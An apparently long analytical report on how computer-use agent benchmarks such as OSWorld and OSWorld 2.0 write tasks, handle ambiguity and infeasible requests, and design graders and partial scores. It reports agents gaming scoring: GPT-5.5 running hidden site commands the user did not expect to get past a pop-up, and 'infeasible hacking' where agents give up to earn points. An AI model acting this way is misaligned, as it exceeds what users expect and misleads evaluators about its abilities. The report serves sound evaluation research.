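With the tools, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rose only from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. The tools probably helped o3 more partly because a tool call can replace several clicks, which matters most when steps are scarce. But the models also differed in ability, so these two results can't confirm that explanation. Even the strongest models used the tools only 36.3% of the time. *OSWorld-MCP* argues that comparing agents that have such tools with agents that have only the screen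 is unfair, and o3's gain is large enough to distort a ranking.

### What still images miss

A person watches the screen continuously, but an agent sees one still image, thinks for a few seconds and then acts. Anything that moves in the meantime can make the action wrong.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to open the booking page for Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, and select the Deluxe Suite. A pop-up offering $88 off drifts around the screen and gets in the way. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot and clicks where it was, but by then the pop-up has moved. If it moved at 50 pixels a second and the agent took four seconds to reply, the click would miss by 200 pixels. Reading the screenshot more accurately wouldn't help, and thinking for longer would make the miss worse.

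*OSWorld 2.0* describes this as a structural limit of agents that work from screenshots that no amount of extra reasoning can overcome. Its own results suggest this claim is too strong. Claude Opus 4.7 met the moving pop-up and still reached the checkout page, and the paper's evidence table counts the obstacle as handled. But "handled" also covers workarounds, so the agent may not have hit the button by aiming at it.

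After repeated trouble with the pop-up, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code, found a hidden command for opening the checkout and ran it directly. The grader gave full marks because the right room was on the checkout page. Similarly, in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. Neither success shows that the agent can react to a moving screen.

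OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks with moving screens. GPT-5.5 completed half of them and Opus 4.7 a third, both well above their overall completion rates. At least two of GPT-5.5's three successes came from avoiding the problem, so its result is weak evidence that it handles moving screens well.

Still images also lose information about time. In a video-editing task, the agent had to recreate a reference video from three clips. It extracted frames from the reference, which showed what was on screen but not how long a transition lasted or how fast the text moved. Screenshots can also miss brief notifications, and they don't capture sound. Xie and colleagues built a screen recorder into OSWorld but left it out of their tests because the models of 2024 couldn't make good use of video.

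### How much of the score measures screen control

Much of OSWorld doesn't require pointing and clicking. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the 361 tasks (roughly 54) with only a terminal. In another 30% (roughly 108), it can replace much of the intended screen work with commands and Python scripts. The remaining 200 or so depend heavily on the screen.

In some of the terminal tasks, the user explicitly asks for the terminal, as in a request for help closing a frozen word processor "from the command line". Others leave the method open. Installing a VS Code extension from a file, for example, takes either a few clicks or one command. Another of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to see which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest.

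These estimates come from the same two-reviewer check as the estimate for live web data. They measure what is possible rather than what agents do, but Epoch AI also saw agents take these shortcuts. On the official leaderboard, models with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the screen. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 installed two Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though it had no such tool.

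For OSWorld 2.0, there are figures on what agents did, because the labels that GPT-5.5 assigned to each attempt also cover its main strategy:

| Model | Mainly code, files or hidden commands | Mainly the screen | A mix of both | Mostly searching and retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 27% | 47% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 14% | 62% | 7% |
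| MiniMax M3 | 13% | 11% | 33% | 43% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed counts and are shares of attempts, not of individual actions. The main text gives different figures, with 78% code for GPT-5.5, and 37% code and 37% screen for Opus 4.7. In both sets of figures, GPT-5.5 relied on code far more than Opus 4.7 did. Although they relied on the screen to very different degrees, the two agents earned nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 49.1% for Opus 4.7 with single actions.

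Shortcuts can reasonably count as computer use. The user wants the blank cells filled and probably doesn't care how. An experienced person might write a script too, and an agent that clicked through 120 cells would be slower and more likely to make a mistake. OSWorld has included command-line tasks from the start, and Epoch AI considers them appropriate in a benchmark of broad computer use.

But shortcuts change what the score can predict. An agent that edits spreadsheet files with Python may be unable to work in an old clinical program that has no scripting and stores its data in a closed format. Companies often want computer-use agents for this kind of software, because programs with a good programming interface can already be automated in other ways. *OSWorld 2.0* describes its evaluation as centered on work through the graphical interface, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that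 works mainly through code in 77 of 108 attempts.

Shortcuts can also produce worse work. In one presentation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on Morph, an effect that animates objects between slides, then delivered a series of finished pictures instead of objects that the user could edit. The result may have looked right on screen, but it lost marks because the grader checked for editable objects. GPT-5.5 was also taking a shortcut when it overwrote the row in the purchase order task, because it was editing the spreadsheet's underlying file directly.

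Shortcuts are fair if the score is meant to show whether an agent gets the work done, except in cases like the hotel booking, where the agent ran hidden commands the user had no reason to expect. They are a problem if a buyer or researcher reads the score as a measure of screen control. Removing the code tool doesn't solve this, since the agent can still open a terminal with the keyboard. *EnvOS* gives its agent a fixed set of browser actions and no terminal, which works for websites but would rule out some ordinary desktop tasks. A simpler option for OSWorld would be to report a separate score for the roughly 200 tasks left over in Epoch AI's classification.

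## Writing tasks that have a clear right outcome

A grader compares the agent's result with the outcome the task's author had in mind. If the instruction also fits other outcomes, an agent can do what the user asked and still score 0. So the author needs an instruction that sounds like something a person would say but leaves no doubt about what counts as done, which is hard to write because people rarely talk that precisely.

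### Where the tasks come from

Xie and colleagues took many of OSWorld's tasks from sources of computer help such as official guides, video tutorials, how-to sites and forums. They used views and votes to pick popular and helpful posts. Tasks that involve several programs were harder to find online, so they wrote many of those themselves. Another 84 tasks came from older benchmarks.

Two other members of the team reviewed each task for feasibility and ambiguity. Once the setup and the grader were ready, two people who had not prepared the task tried to complete it, and the team revised whatever had gone wrong. Despite more than 400 hours of checks before release, outside users later reported about 300 problems. Two people can try only a few of the possible ways to complete a task, and students on the same project probably read an instruction much as its author does.

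Many forum posts are questions, and the natural reply to a question is advice. In one OSWorld task that Epoch AI criticises, the user complains that Chrome on a Surface Pro always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" A grader that inspects the machine presumably looks for a changed setting, so an agent that only answered the question would fail.

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and each annotator took a task from the first idea to the finished grader. They learned unfamiliar programs from tutorials and documentation, then drafted tasks based on forum discussions, tutorials and their own work. Each draft had to specify the instruction, the input files and the expected final state. A second annotator reviewed the draft for ambiguity before anyone built the task.

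The team also tried three other sources of tasks, with less success. Interviews with professionals gave good ideas but took too much effort to scale. Questionnaires gave few usable tasks, because people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A language model proposed tasks quickly, but *OSWorld 2.0* lists three recurring faults: the input files looked unrealistic, the workflows combined unrelated operations, and the designs overlooked other valid solutions. The last fault matters most for scoring, because it can let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work.

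A real Airbnb receipt in one expense task lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so an agent can easily copy the wrong amount. According to the paper, synthetic receipts lack this source of error.

After building a task, the team had two independent annotators complete it and then ran several strong agents on it. The agents' attempts revealed solutions that the task's author hadn't expected. If a task remained infeasible or ambiguous after revision, the team removed it.

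### How long the tasks are

In longer tasks, the task's author and the agent have more chances to interpret something differently. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the fewest actions a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Epoch AI puts the median at six steps, with about 12% of tasks needing more than 20 and 5% needing more than 50. Filling the background of an open image with green takes six steps, while grading a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet takes 104.

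In a 2025 study, Abhyankar and colleagues found that even the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds. Later steps also took longer than earlier ones, because the model had to read the record of all previous steps each time.

OSWorld 2.0's median task time of 1.6 hours is based on estimates. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, and the team took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. For example, ranges of 30 to 60 minutes and one to two hours have midpoints of 45 and 90 minutes, which gives an estimate of 64 minutes. About 70% of the tasks are estimated to take more than an hour. The original OSWorld's median of 112 seconds comes from timing students who had never seen the tasks. The paper's claim that the new tasks take 48 times as long is therefore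 rough, but no difference in method could explain a gap that large.

Long tasks take more time to check. If the average task took about as long as the median one, having two people complete all 108 would take roughly 350 hours, before any revisions. Long tasks are also harder to write without flaws. If each checkpoint had a 1% chance of being unclear, a task with 27 checkpoints would have a 24% chance (1 − 0.99²⁷) of containing at least one unclear checkpoint.

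A single unclear checkpoint can keep an agent from completing a task under binary scoring. None of the four models in the *OSWorld 2.0* breakdown completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which each take people more than two and a half hours. The paper attributes this to agents losing track of information, which is probably the main cause, but one unfair checkpoint in each task would also produce scores of zero.

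### One instruction, several right answers

In one presentation task that Epoch AI examines, the user wants the first text box aligned right on slide 3, centred on slide 4 and aligned left on slide 5. "Align" could mean moving the text within its box or moving the box on the slide. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers found this unclear, while the other thought the word more naturally referred to the text.

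Two of the slides have a second problem because their text boxes belong to a group that the program treats as one object. "The first textbox" could mean only the top box or every box in the group. On slide 4, an agent could reasonably centre the text in the top box or in all the boxes, or move the whole group to the middle of the slide. The benchmark's expected result is centred text in the top box. One reviewer thought that was the best guess, and the other thought the task was fatally ambiguous. An agent that chose differently would presumably fail, even if it carried out its choice correctly.

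XLANG Lab found similar gaps in simpler tasks. In one, the user wants to join two CSV files, which are plain-text tables whose first line usually names the columns. If each file has a header and ten rows of data, pasting one after the other gives 22 lines, with a second header in the middle. Leaving out the second header gives 21. Either result fits the instruction, so XLANG Lab decided that the grader must accept every valid way of joining the files.

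OSWorld's double-spacing task has an empty line between its two paragraphs. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once also changes the spacing of the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time does not. Few users would care, but a grader that compares every line with a single reference result would fail one of the two agents. XLANG Lab counts both results as correct. Windows Agent Arena has a task with almost the same wording. Bonatti and colleagues adapted most of that benchmark's tasks from OSWorld, so an unclear instruction in OSWorld can easily end up there too.

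The number of ambiguous tasks is hard to estimate. Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld, because people passed 72% of the tasks in the original study. But people can also pass an ambiguous task by guessing right, so the true share could be higher.

### Three ways to repair an unclear task

The most direct fix is to make the instructions more specific. XLANG Lab added exact file paths, formats, measurements and restrictions such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions. For the double-spacing task, the instruction could add that the empty line should stay as it is. This would make the right outcome clear, but hardly any real user would mention the empty line. The agent would also have less to work out, so scores before and after the change would not be fully comparable.

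An author can instead keep the natural wording and accept several results. For the CSV task, this could mean storing both versions as reference results and giving full marks for either. The user's request stays realistic, but the grader becomes more complicated. If a task leaves three choices open, with two options for each, the grader needs eight reference results unless it can check each choice separately. The author also has to anticipate every option, and XLANG Lab concluded that even everyday tasks allow far more approaches than their authors expect.

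Some tasks cannot be fixed. Epoch AI could not work out what the "IMDB Top 30 list" in one OSWorld task refers to, so nobody can decide which reference results would be right. OSWorld 2.0 accepts variations when the range of valid results is limited, and otherwise tightens the instruction or drops the task. Dropping tasks leaves a fair set, but biases it towards work whose result is easy to describe. For example, a request to make a presentation look more professional is realistic but would be hard to keep in the benchmark.

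For short tasks, accepting several results seems the best default, because it doesn't require changing the user's wording. More specific wording makes more sense when there are too many alternatives to list.

### Guessing and asking

Some ambiguity can also be worth keeping in a task. People often leave things out when they hand work to an assistant, and Epoch AI considers it desirable for an agent to make a reasonable guess. Its reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code better were less likely to call a task fatally ambiguous, which suggests that guessing well depends partly on expertise.

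Epoch AI treats interpreting the instruction as a separate skill from using the computer, and was surprised by how often interpretation was by far the hardest part of a task. A single score mixes the two skills. The benchmark also penalizes a wrong guess more severely than a user would, because the agent gets no second chance. If a colleague centred the wrong text box, the user would say so and the colleague would fix it in seconds.

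The original OSWorld has no action that lets an unsure agent ask the user a question. In OSWorld 2.0, agents can question a user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers using only the facts the task's author supplied. Six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent notices a problem and asks about it.

One task is a visa application in which the bank certificate shows too little money. The application site warns that it will reject such applicants. Claude Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires before it stopped to ask, while weaker agents submitted the incomplete application. Across the six tasks, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but each fully completed only one task.

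The simulated user can also make mistakes, so annotators checked whether its replies were reasonable. They approved all of Sonnet 4.6's. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a check of 20 tasks with 20 situations each, or 400 replies per model. But it reports 95.83% for Claude Opus 4.6, which matches 115 out of 120 and no whole number out of 400, so the check probably covered only the six tasks.

Asking the simulated user helps only with gaps the task's author knows about. In the visa task, the author deliberately included the shortfall and prepared an answer. If an agent asked whether "align" meant the text or the box, and the author had never considered the question, the simulated user would presumably have no basis for an answer.

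### Tasks that cannot be done

People on forums sometimes ask for features that a program has dropped or never had. Xie and colleagues kept 30 such requests as infeasible tasks. Ten of the 26 tasks for the image editor GIMP are infeasible, compared with none of the 47 for the presentation program Impress.

Recognising an impossible request is a useful skill that agents still lack in other settings. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks after removing a software tool that each task needed. Even the best model wrongly carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks. Carrying on often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

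Proving that a task is impossible is hard because the benchmark author has to rule out every method. The VS Code background task turned out to be feasible when agents found a suitable extension. In other tasks, agents got around a program's missing feature by using a second program. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* reports that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 tasks that should have been impossible without the missing tools. Either the model found other routes or the original benchmarks' checks were too easy to pass.

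An instruction's wording can also leave the right outcome unclear. Some OSWorld instructions didn't specify whether the user wanted to download an image by any means, which is feasible, or to download it in GIMP, which is not. In another task, the user asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is already unavailable, so an agent could fairly report either success or failure.

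### Points for giving up

An agent passes an infeasible task by outputting FAIL, whether or not it has understood the problem. A program that did this immediately on every task would pass all 30 infeasible tasks and no others:

30 / 369 = 8.1%

In the 2024 tests, the best agent working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%, so this program would have beaten every screenshot-only agent. It would have scored 38% on the GIMP tasks.

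More generally, let *q* be the share of infeasible tasks, *f* the agent's success rate on feasible tasks and *g* its success rate on infeasible ones. Then

score = (1 − *q*)*f* + *qg*

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reported these rates separately for two models on OSWorld. He, Jin and Liu made their own model, PC Agent-E, by training Qwen2.5-VL-72B further on recorded Windows tasks.

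| Model | 339 feasible tasks | 30 infeasible tasks | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.4% | 86.7% | 11.1% |
| PC Agent-E | 10.9% | 63.3% | 14.9% |

Qwen passed 26 infeasible tasks and about 15 feasible ones, so it earned nearly two thirds of its score by giving up. PC Agent-E did two and a half times as well on the tasks that required real work, yet its total was only a third higher. (Its two success rates actually combine to 15.2%, slightly more than the reported total.)

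He et al. call this "infeasible hacking", though a weak model may be giving up whenever it gets stuck rather than following a strategy. Xie et al. had already noticed in 2024 that some agents output FAIL too readily.

Strong agents, by contrast, can lose points by never giving up on infeasible tasks. An agent that did this but completed every feasible task would score 339/369, or 91.9%. Up to half of the roughly 60 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 fails could be infeasible ones on which it kept trying.

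### Why WindowsAgentArena-V2 removed them

Like OSWorld, the original Windows Agent Arena rewarded agents for giving up on infeasible tasks. He and colleagues removed all of these tasks for WindowsAgentArena-V2, which has 141 tasks instead of 154. They called this a temporary solution and argued that measuring feasible work was more useful while agents were still so weak. The best agent in their tests scored only 36%, so that argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The scoring problem was real, but they also had an interest in removing the infeasible tasks, because the best agent was their own PC Agent-E, which does worse on such tasks than the model it was built from.

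V2 also restores a snapshot of the virtual machine between tasks. The original did not, so one task could affect the next. The team installed missing software and added an automatic check of the starting state, with up to three restarts. This cut setup failures from 10–30%, depending on the hardware, to below 5%. They also corrected graders, including one that gave full marks to agents that deleted the entire browsing history when the user wanted only YouTube entries removed. For a few complex tasks, people scored the attempts.

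Removing infeasible tasks stops agents from earning points just by giving up, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether an agent recognises an impossible request. A better solution would be to keep these tasks and report their results separately, along with how often the agent gives up on feasible tasks. Subtracting that rate from the success rate on infeasible tasks gives 0 for a program that always gives up. An agent that correctly rejects 80% of infeasible tasks and wrongly rejects 5% of feasible ones would score 75.

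He and colleagues suggest checking the agent's reason for giving up. An agent that explains which feature GIMP lacks has shown more understanding than one that outputs FAIL after three missed clicks. But a person or another AI model would have to judge the explanation. OSWorld 2.0 avoids the issue by removing tasks that turn out to be infeasible. Its nearest equivalent is a task like the visa application, where the agent has to ask for help before it can finish properly. Giving up at the start would presumably earn nothing.

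## Writing the grader

Once the right outcome is clear, someone has to write a program to recognise it. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task on average writing and examining OSWorld's graders, or roughly 740 hours for all 369 tasks. Preparing the starting states took about half as long. A scripted grader has much less information than a person watching the agent would. It receives a file, a setting or the text of a web page, so its result depends on which data it checks and how it compares them with the expected outcome.

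### The parts of a grader

An OSWorld task file describes the grader in a few fields. According to the guide to these files, `func` names the comparison function, `result` gives the location of the agent's work, `expected` gives the reference result, and `postconfig` lists steps to run after the agent stops and before the comparison starts. The format has spread beyond OSWorld. Scale AI's *Desktop Verifiers*, the guide to a company's own test environments, describes the same four fields and a fifth for extra comparison options.

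The most common post-config step is saving the open file. LibreOffice keeps changes in memory until someone saves them, so the file on disk may still be the old version when the agent stops. In one OSWorld task about tab stops, the post-config steps bring the document's window to the front, wait half a second and press Ctrl+S. Scale AI's *Task Components* recommends such a step because most applications don't save automatically.

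Saving the agent's open file before grading is lenient, since a real user might lose the unsaved work. It can also make the grader fail correct work. If the agent edits the file on disk with a script while an older copy is open in LibreOffice, pressing Ctrl+S may overwrite the edits with the old copy.

Next, a getter function fetches the evidence. Its source depends on the program:

| Program | Where OSWorld's graders look |
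|---|---|
| LibreOffice | The saved document, or its underlying XML for properties that the usual Python packages can't read |
| Thunderbird | The email profile folder, or the accessibility tree for a message the agent has written but not sent |
| VLC | The settings file, the player's built-in web interface, output files or the accessibility tree |
| Chrome | The running browser, through an automation library, and the source code of web pages |
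| VS Code | Edited files, the settings file, or an extension the team wrote to report the editor's state |
| GIMP | The exported image or the program's settings files |

The reference result can be a complete file, such as a correctly edited spreadsheet, or a simple rule, such as requiring that no Amazon cookies remain in the browser. The comparison function scores the agent's work against it. OSWorld has 134 such functions for its 369 tasks, so each covers fewer than three tasks on average. A mistake in one function therefore affects few tasks, but testers also have few chances to notice it.

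*MacAgentBench* also divides grading into getters and comparison functions. Of its 156 getters, 88 run shell commands, 48 use Apple's scripting language, AppleScript, to query Mac programs, and 20 are Python scripts. The team wrote four variants of each of 169 original tasks, changing the names, dates and wording, for a total of 676. A fault in one original's grader could therefore carry over to four tasks, or 0.6% of the benchmark.

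The paper stresses that its graders are deterministic, meaning that the same final state always gets the same verdict, right or wrong.

### Combining several checks

Many tasks need more than one check. If the user wants a file renamed and moved, both checks have to pass. If the user would accept either of two file formats, only one check has to pass. When each check returns 0 or 1, the grader takes the lowest result if all checks must pass and the highest if one is enough.

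Combining scores is harder when they are fractions. Suppose a grader compares three chapters of an e-book with the reference and gives each 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.73 and averaging them gives 0.9, so averaging is fairer to an agent whose output has many small differences. But if one chapter is missing and the other two are perfect, averaging still gives 0.67, while multiplication gives 0. XLANG Lab switched OSWorld's e-book grader from multiplication to averaging because multiplication had caused problems.

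The original OSWorld allows a grader to return a fraction for partly achieved goals, so *OSWorld 2.0* is only roughly right to describe it as pass or fail. The best agent in Xie and colleagues' tests scored 12.24%, or 45.2 of 369 tasks, so some of its attempts probably earned fractions. XLANG Lab later made the function that compares Word documents return a score from 0 to 1 as well.

### Three attempts at one spreadsheet

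The OSWorld task of filling blank cells with the value above shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose the sheet has only five rows of data, with regions in column A, dates in column B and amounts in column C. Only column A has blanks. A simple grader could work like this:

```
after the agent stops:
    bring the spreadsheet window to the front
    press Ctrl+S and wait half a second

result    = fetch orders.xlsx from the virtual machine
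reference = download orders_correct.xlsx

if result is missing:
    return 0

for each cell from A2 to C6:
    if contents of cell in result differ from reference:
        return 0

return 1
```

Three agents try the task. The first types the missing regions into the blank cells. The second enters formulas that copy the cell above. The third selects the top cell and drags it down the whole column, which overwrites "South" in A5. None of them changes the dates or amounts.

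| Cell | Start | Reference | Typed values | Formulas | Dragged down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | North | North | North | North | North |
| A3 | (blank) | North | North | =A2 | North |
| A4 | (blank) | North | North | =A3 | North |
| A5 | South | South | South | South | North |
| A6 | (blank) | South | South | =A5 | North |

The grader correctly passes the first attempt and fails the third. It also fails the second, because the text "=A2" differs from "North". The user asked only for the blanks to have the value above, and the first two sheets look identical on screen, so by that standard the second verdict is a false negative.

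The obvious fix is to compare the values the cells display instead of their contents. With this change, the second attempt passes and the third still fails. XLANG Lab made a similar change to OSWorld after finding that its graders rejected formulas that worked just as well as the expected ones.

This repair can still fail because openpyxl, the Python package that OSWorld's graders mainly use for spreadsheets, doesn't calculate formulas. It can read either the formula or the last value that a spreadsheet program stored with it. If an agent writes the formulas with a script and no spreadsheet program recalculates the file, there are no stored values. The grader would then find three blanks, even though the sheet looks complete when someone opens it in a spreadsheet program. To avoid this, the post-config steps could open the file in LibreOffice, recalculate it and save it.

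### When a looser check goes too far

It is also debatable whether the formulas are correct. *How to Fill Empty Cells with Value from Above or Below* (2023), a tutorial from a site that OSWorld used as a source of tasks, explains that people fill such gaps to filter the data or summarise it in pivot tables. Formulas are fine for both, but sorting can change their results. If the user sorts the rows by amount and the last order moves to the top, its formula normally still refers to the cell above, which is now the column heading, so the order's region becomes "Region".

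Microsoft's *Fill a Value Down into Blank Cells in a Column* gives a short program that avoids this problem by entering formulas in the blank cells and then replacing the formulas with their values. The second agent only entered the formulas. That is enough for a user who wants to read or filter the sheet, so failing the attempt would be a false negative, but passing it would be a false positive if the user needs to sort the sheet. The task's author has to decide which user the task is for, because the instruction doesn't specify.

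Looser rules let through worse mistakes. The dragged-down sheet has the right value in 13 of the 15 cells from A2 to C6, or 87%. A grader that required only 85% of the cells to match would pass it, and so would one that checked only for remaining blanks.

| Rule for passing | Typed values | Formulas | Dragged down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell has the same contents | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Every cell displays the same value | Pass | Pass | Fail |
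| At least 85% of displayed values match | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No blank cells remain | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Suppose 60 of 100 attempts have typed values, 20 have formulas and 20 have the dragged-down column. The first rule gives a score of 60%, the second 80% and the other two 100%. If formulas count as correct, the true success rate is 80%, so the first rule's score is 20 points too low and the last two rules' scores are 20 points too high.

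Another weakness of the 85% rule is that it counts cells that were correct before the agent started. Only three of the 15 cells start blank, so the untouched sheet matches the reference in 12 cells, or 80%. A grader that returned this similarity as the score would give 0.8 to an agent that did nothing. A better grader would score only the cells that had to change and separately require the others to stay the same. The dragged-down attempt would then fail because it changed A5.

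### Choosing what to ignore

Each comparison function needs its own list of differences to ignore, because no tolerance suits every task. XLANG Lab made OSWorld's spreadsheet graders ignore dollar signs in currency fields, which is sensible when the task is to calculate a total. If the user had asked for the column to be formatted as currency, the grader would need to check for the dollar sign.

Colours have the same problem because a request for a purple, red or green background could mean many shades, so XLANG Lab added ranges of acceptable colour. For PDFs that contain images, it compares perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from an image's overall appearance, so small visual differences don't count. These hashes may also miss a small change that the user asked for.

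A grader can also compare the whole file or check only one property. Comparing the whole file catches unwanted changes, such as a deleted paragraph, but can fail a correct attempt because of a harmless change elsewhere. Checking one property, such as the page size or the frozen rows, avoids that problem but may miss serious damage to the rest of the file. For many editing tasks, the best compromise is to check the requested property strictly and the remaining text loosely.

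Storing several reference results, as for the joined CSV files, works poorly for formulas because nobody can list every valid version. An agent could fill A3 with `=A2`, `=$A$2` or a longer formula with the same result. A grader that compares displayed values accepts all of them.

### Final state or path

OSWorld's graders mainly check the final state, an approach Scale AI also recommends in *Task Components*. This suits most requests, but some instructions restrict the method, for example by allowing only an image editor's built-in features. Checking only the finished image often doesn't show whether the agent followed that restriction.

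Checking the path has the opposite weakness. A grader that required a click on the Save button would fail an agent that pressed Ctrl+S. *WindowsWorld*, which checks intermediate steps, tries to avoid this by describing states instead of actions. A language model drafts the checks for each task, and a second step removes requirements such as clicking a particular button and keeps ones such as having the right file open. People then confirm that each state is necessary to finish the task.

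That confirmation is hard to get right. An agent might edit a spreadsheet through PowerShell, a Windows command line included in the benchmark, without opening the file on screen. A check for an open file would then fail a correct attempt, or at least lower its intermediate score.

An agent can cause problems that appear in neither the requested file nor the expected steps, such as damaged documents, leftover processes and exposed passwords. OSWorld 2.0 runs separate checks for such side effects on a subset of its tasks. It reports the results apart from the task score, so an agent can earn full marks and still fail a safety check.

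### Binary completion and partial score

The blank-cell task has one outcome to check, so a single verdict is enough. For OSWorld 2.0's long tasks, the grader checks a list of weighted checkpoints, and the benchmark calculates both of its scores from them.

Let *wⱼ* be the weight of checkpoint *j*, with all the weights in a task adding up to 1. Let *cⱼ* be 1 if the final state meets the checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't. The score *s* for one task is

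*s* = *w₁c₁* + *w₂c₂* + … + *wₘcₘ*

where *m* is the number of checkpoints. For a benchmark of *N* tasks,

partial score = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *s_N*) / *N*

binary completion = (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

In a simplified expense-claim example with invented weights, agent A fills in everything correctly but never submits the claim, while agent B submits it with one wrong amount.

| Requirement | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
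|---|---|---|---|
| Correct employee number and cost centre | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Five correct amounts, 0.10 each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correct account codes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Receipts attached | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Claim submitted to the right approver | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Task score** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

Neither agent completes the task, so both get 0 under binary completion. Both get 0.90 under partial scoring, but they leave the user in quite different positions. Agent A's claim still needs one click, and the user will get no money until somebody notices. Agent B's claim has been submitted with an error in it.

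The two measures can also rank agents differently. An agent that scores 1, 0.2 and 0 on three tasks has a partial score of 40% and completes one of them. An agent that scores 0.6 on all three has a partial score of 60% but completes none. In OSWorld 2.0's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 limited to one action per step have almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 49.3%, but Opus 4.8 completed 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 only 14.

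Epoch AI charts OSWorld 2.0 results by binary completion, which is sensible for readers who want to know how often an agent finishes a job but harsh for long tasks. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷).

Real checkpoints are far from independent. The best configuration in the paper has a partial score of 54.8% and completes 20.6% of tasks. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each checkpoint, it would almost never complete a task. The agent evidently does very well on some tasks and badly on others, which can't be seen from either average by itself.

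### Checkpoints in three benchmarks

OSWorld 2.0, WindowsWorld and MacAgentBench all give partial credit, but they count different things.

| | OSWorld 2.0 | WindowsWorld | MacAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkpoints | All 108 | The feasible ones among 181 | 140 of 676 |
| Average checkpoints per task | 27.25 | 4.97 | 4.1 |
| What the grader examines | Final state | The whole attempt | Final state |
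| Weights | Vary | Equal | Equal |
| Who decides | Mostly scripts | An AI model | Scripts |

OSWorld 2.0 compares the final state with every checkpoint, whatever order the agent worked in, so an agent that attaches the receipts before entering the amounts loses no points. Scripts determine most of the score. An AI model determines the remaining 11.53%, which covers questions such as whether an email suits its purpose.

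WindowsWorld reports an intermediate score, which is the share of checkpoints the agent reached at any point in the attempt, and a final score, which is 1 or 0 for the end result. An agent can therefore open every necessary file and reach most of the checkpoints but still get a final score of 0 because it delivered nothing. Infeasible tasks have only a final score, because no useful progress is possible on them.

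MacAgentBench uses checkpoints only for tasks that involve several applications. Each of these tasks has two to seven checkpoints, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The team labels each checkpoint by the ability it tests, such as finding information or handling files. These labels may show that two agents with the same pass rate are weak at different things.

One of its tasks is to create a calendar and add three events. The grader checks whether the calendar exists and then whether it can find each event, so an agent that forgets one event gets 0.75. But these checkpoints depend on each other. Suppose an agent adds all three events to the user's existing calendar and never creates the new one. If the grader looks for events only in the new calendar, this agent gets 0, while an agent that only creates an empty calendar gets 0.25 for doing less of the work.

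### Partial credit for unusable work

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the user is afraid of spiders and wants them blacked out in a 19-second video of a computer game. An agent estimated where the spiders were and covered those areas with black boxes. About eight and a half seconds in, the box was on the right and missed the spider on the left, so the user would still see it. Other boxes were so large that they hid much of the background. The attempt still scored 0.69.

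Another agent rebuilt a metal bracket from an engineering drawing and scored 0.35. Most of the holes and outer dimensions were right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. A workshop couldn't use that bracket, but an engineer might still save time by correcting the model if the error is easy to find.

The value of partial work depends largely on whether the user can see what is missing or wrong. If an agent leaves the last page of a form empty, the user can see what is left to do. If it enters a wrong amount in one of fifty fields, the user has to check all fifty and may find it quicker to start again. The checkpoint score can still be higher in the second case, because only one field is wrong.

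Agents may also pass some checkpoints with almost no work. The video task requires the original length and frame rate, which an unedited copy under the new file name would have. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a review meant to ensure that checkpoints reflect meaningful progress, but reports no scores for agents that do nothing or simply copy the input. Such scores would be easy to produce and would show how much of each partial score an agent can get without making progress on the task.

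Authors can also make some checkpoints essential, so that the grader gives no credit until the agent meets them. The expense task might require a submitted claim, and the video task might require that no spider is visible. This brings the score closer to what the user gets, but a false negative on an essential checkpoint also lowers the score more. If the grader failed to recognise a submitted claim, the agent would lose every point instead of a tenth of them.

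### Testing graders before release

A grader is a program, so its authors can write unit tests for it. Each test gives the grader a prepared input and compares the output with the expected answer. Good tests for the spreadsheet grader would include the three attempts above, the untouched sheet, and a missing file. The author decides on the right verdict for each one before running the grader.

OSWorld's task writers tested each grader on cases they designed themselves. Other people then checked each task three more times to see whether the grader matched the instruction and accepted different solutions. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that more time and more deliberate attempts to fool the graders could reduce both kinds of error, and left that for future work.

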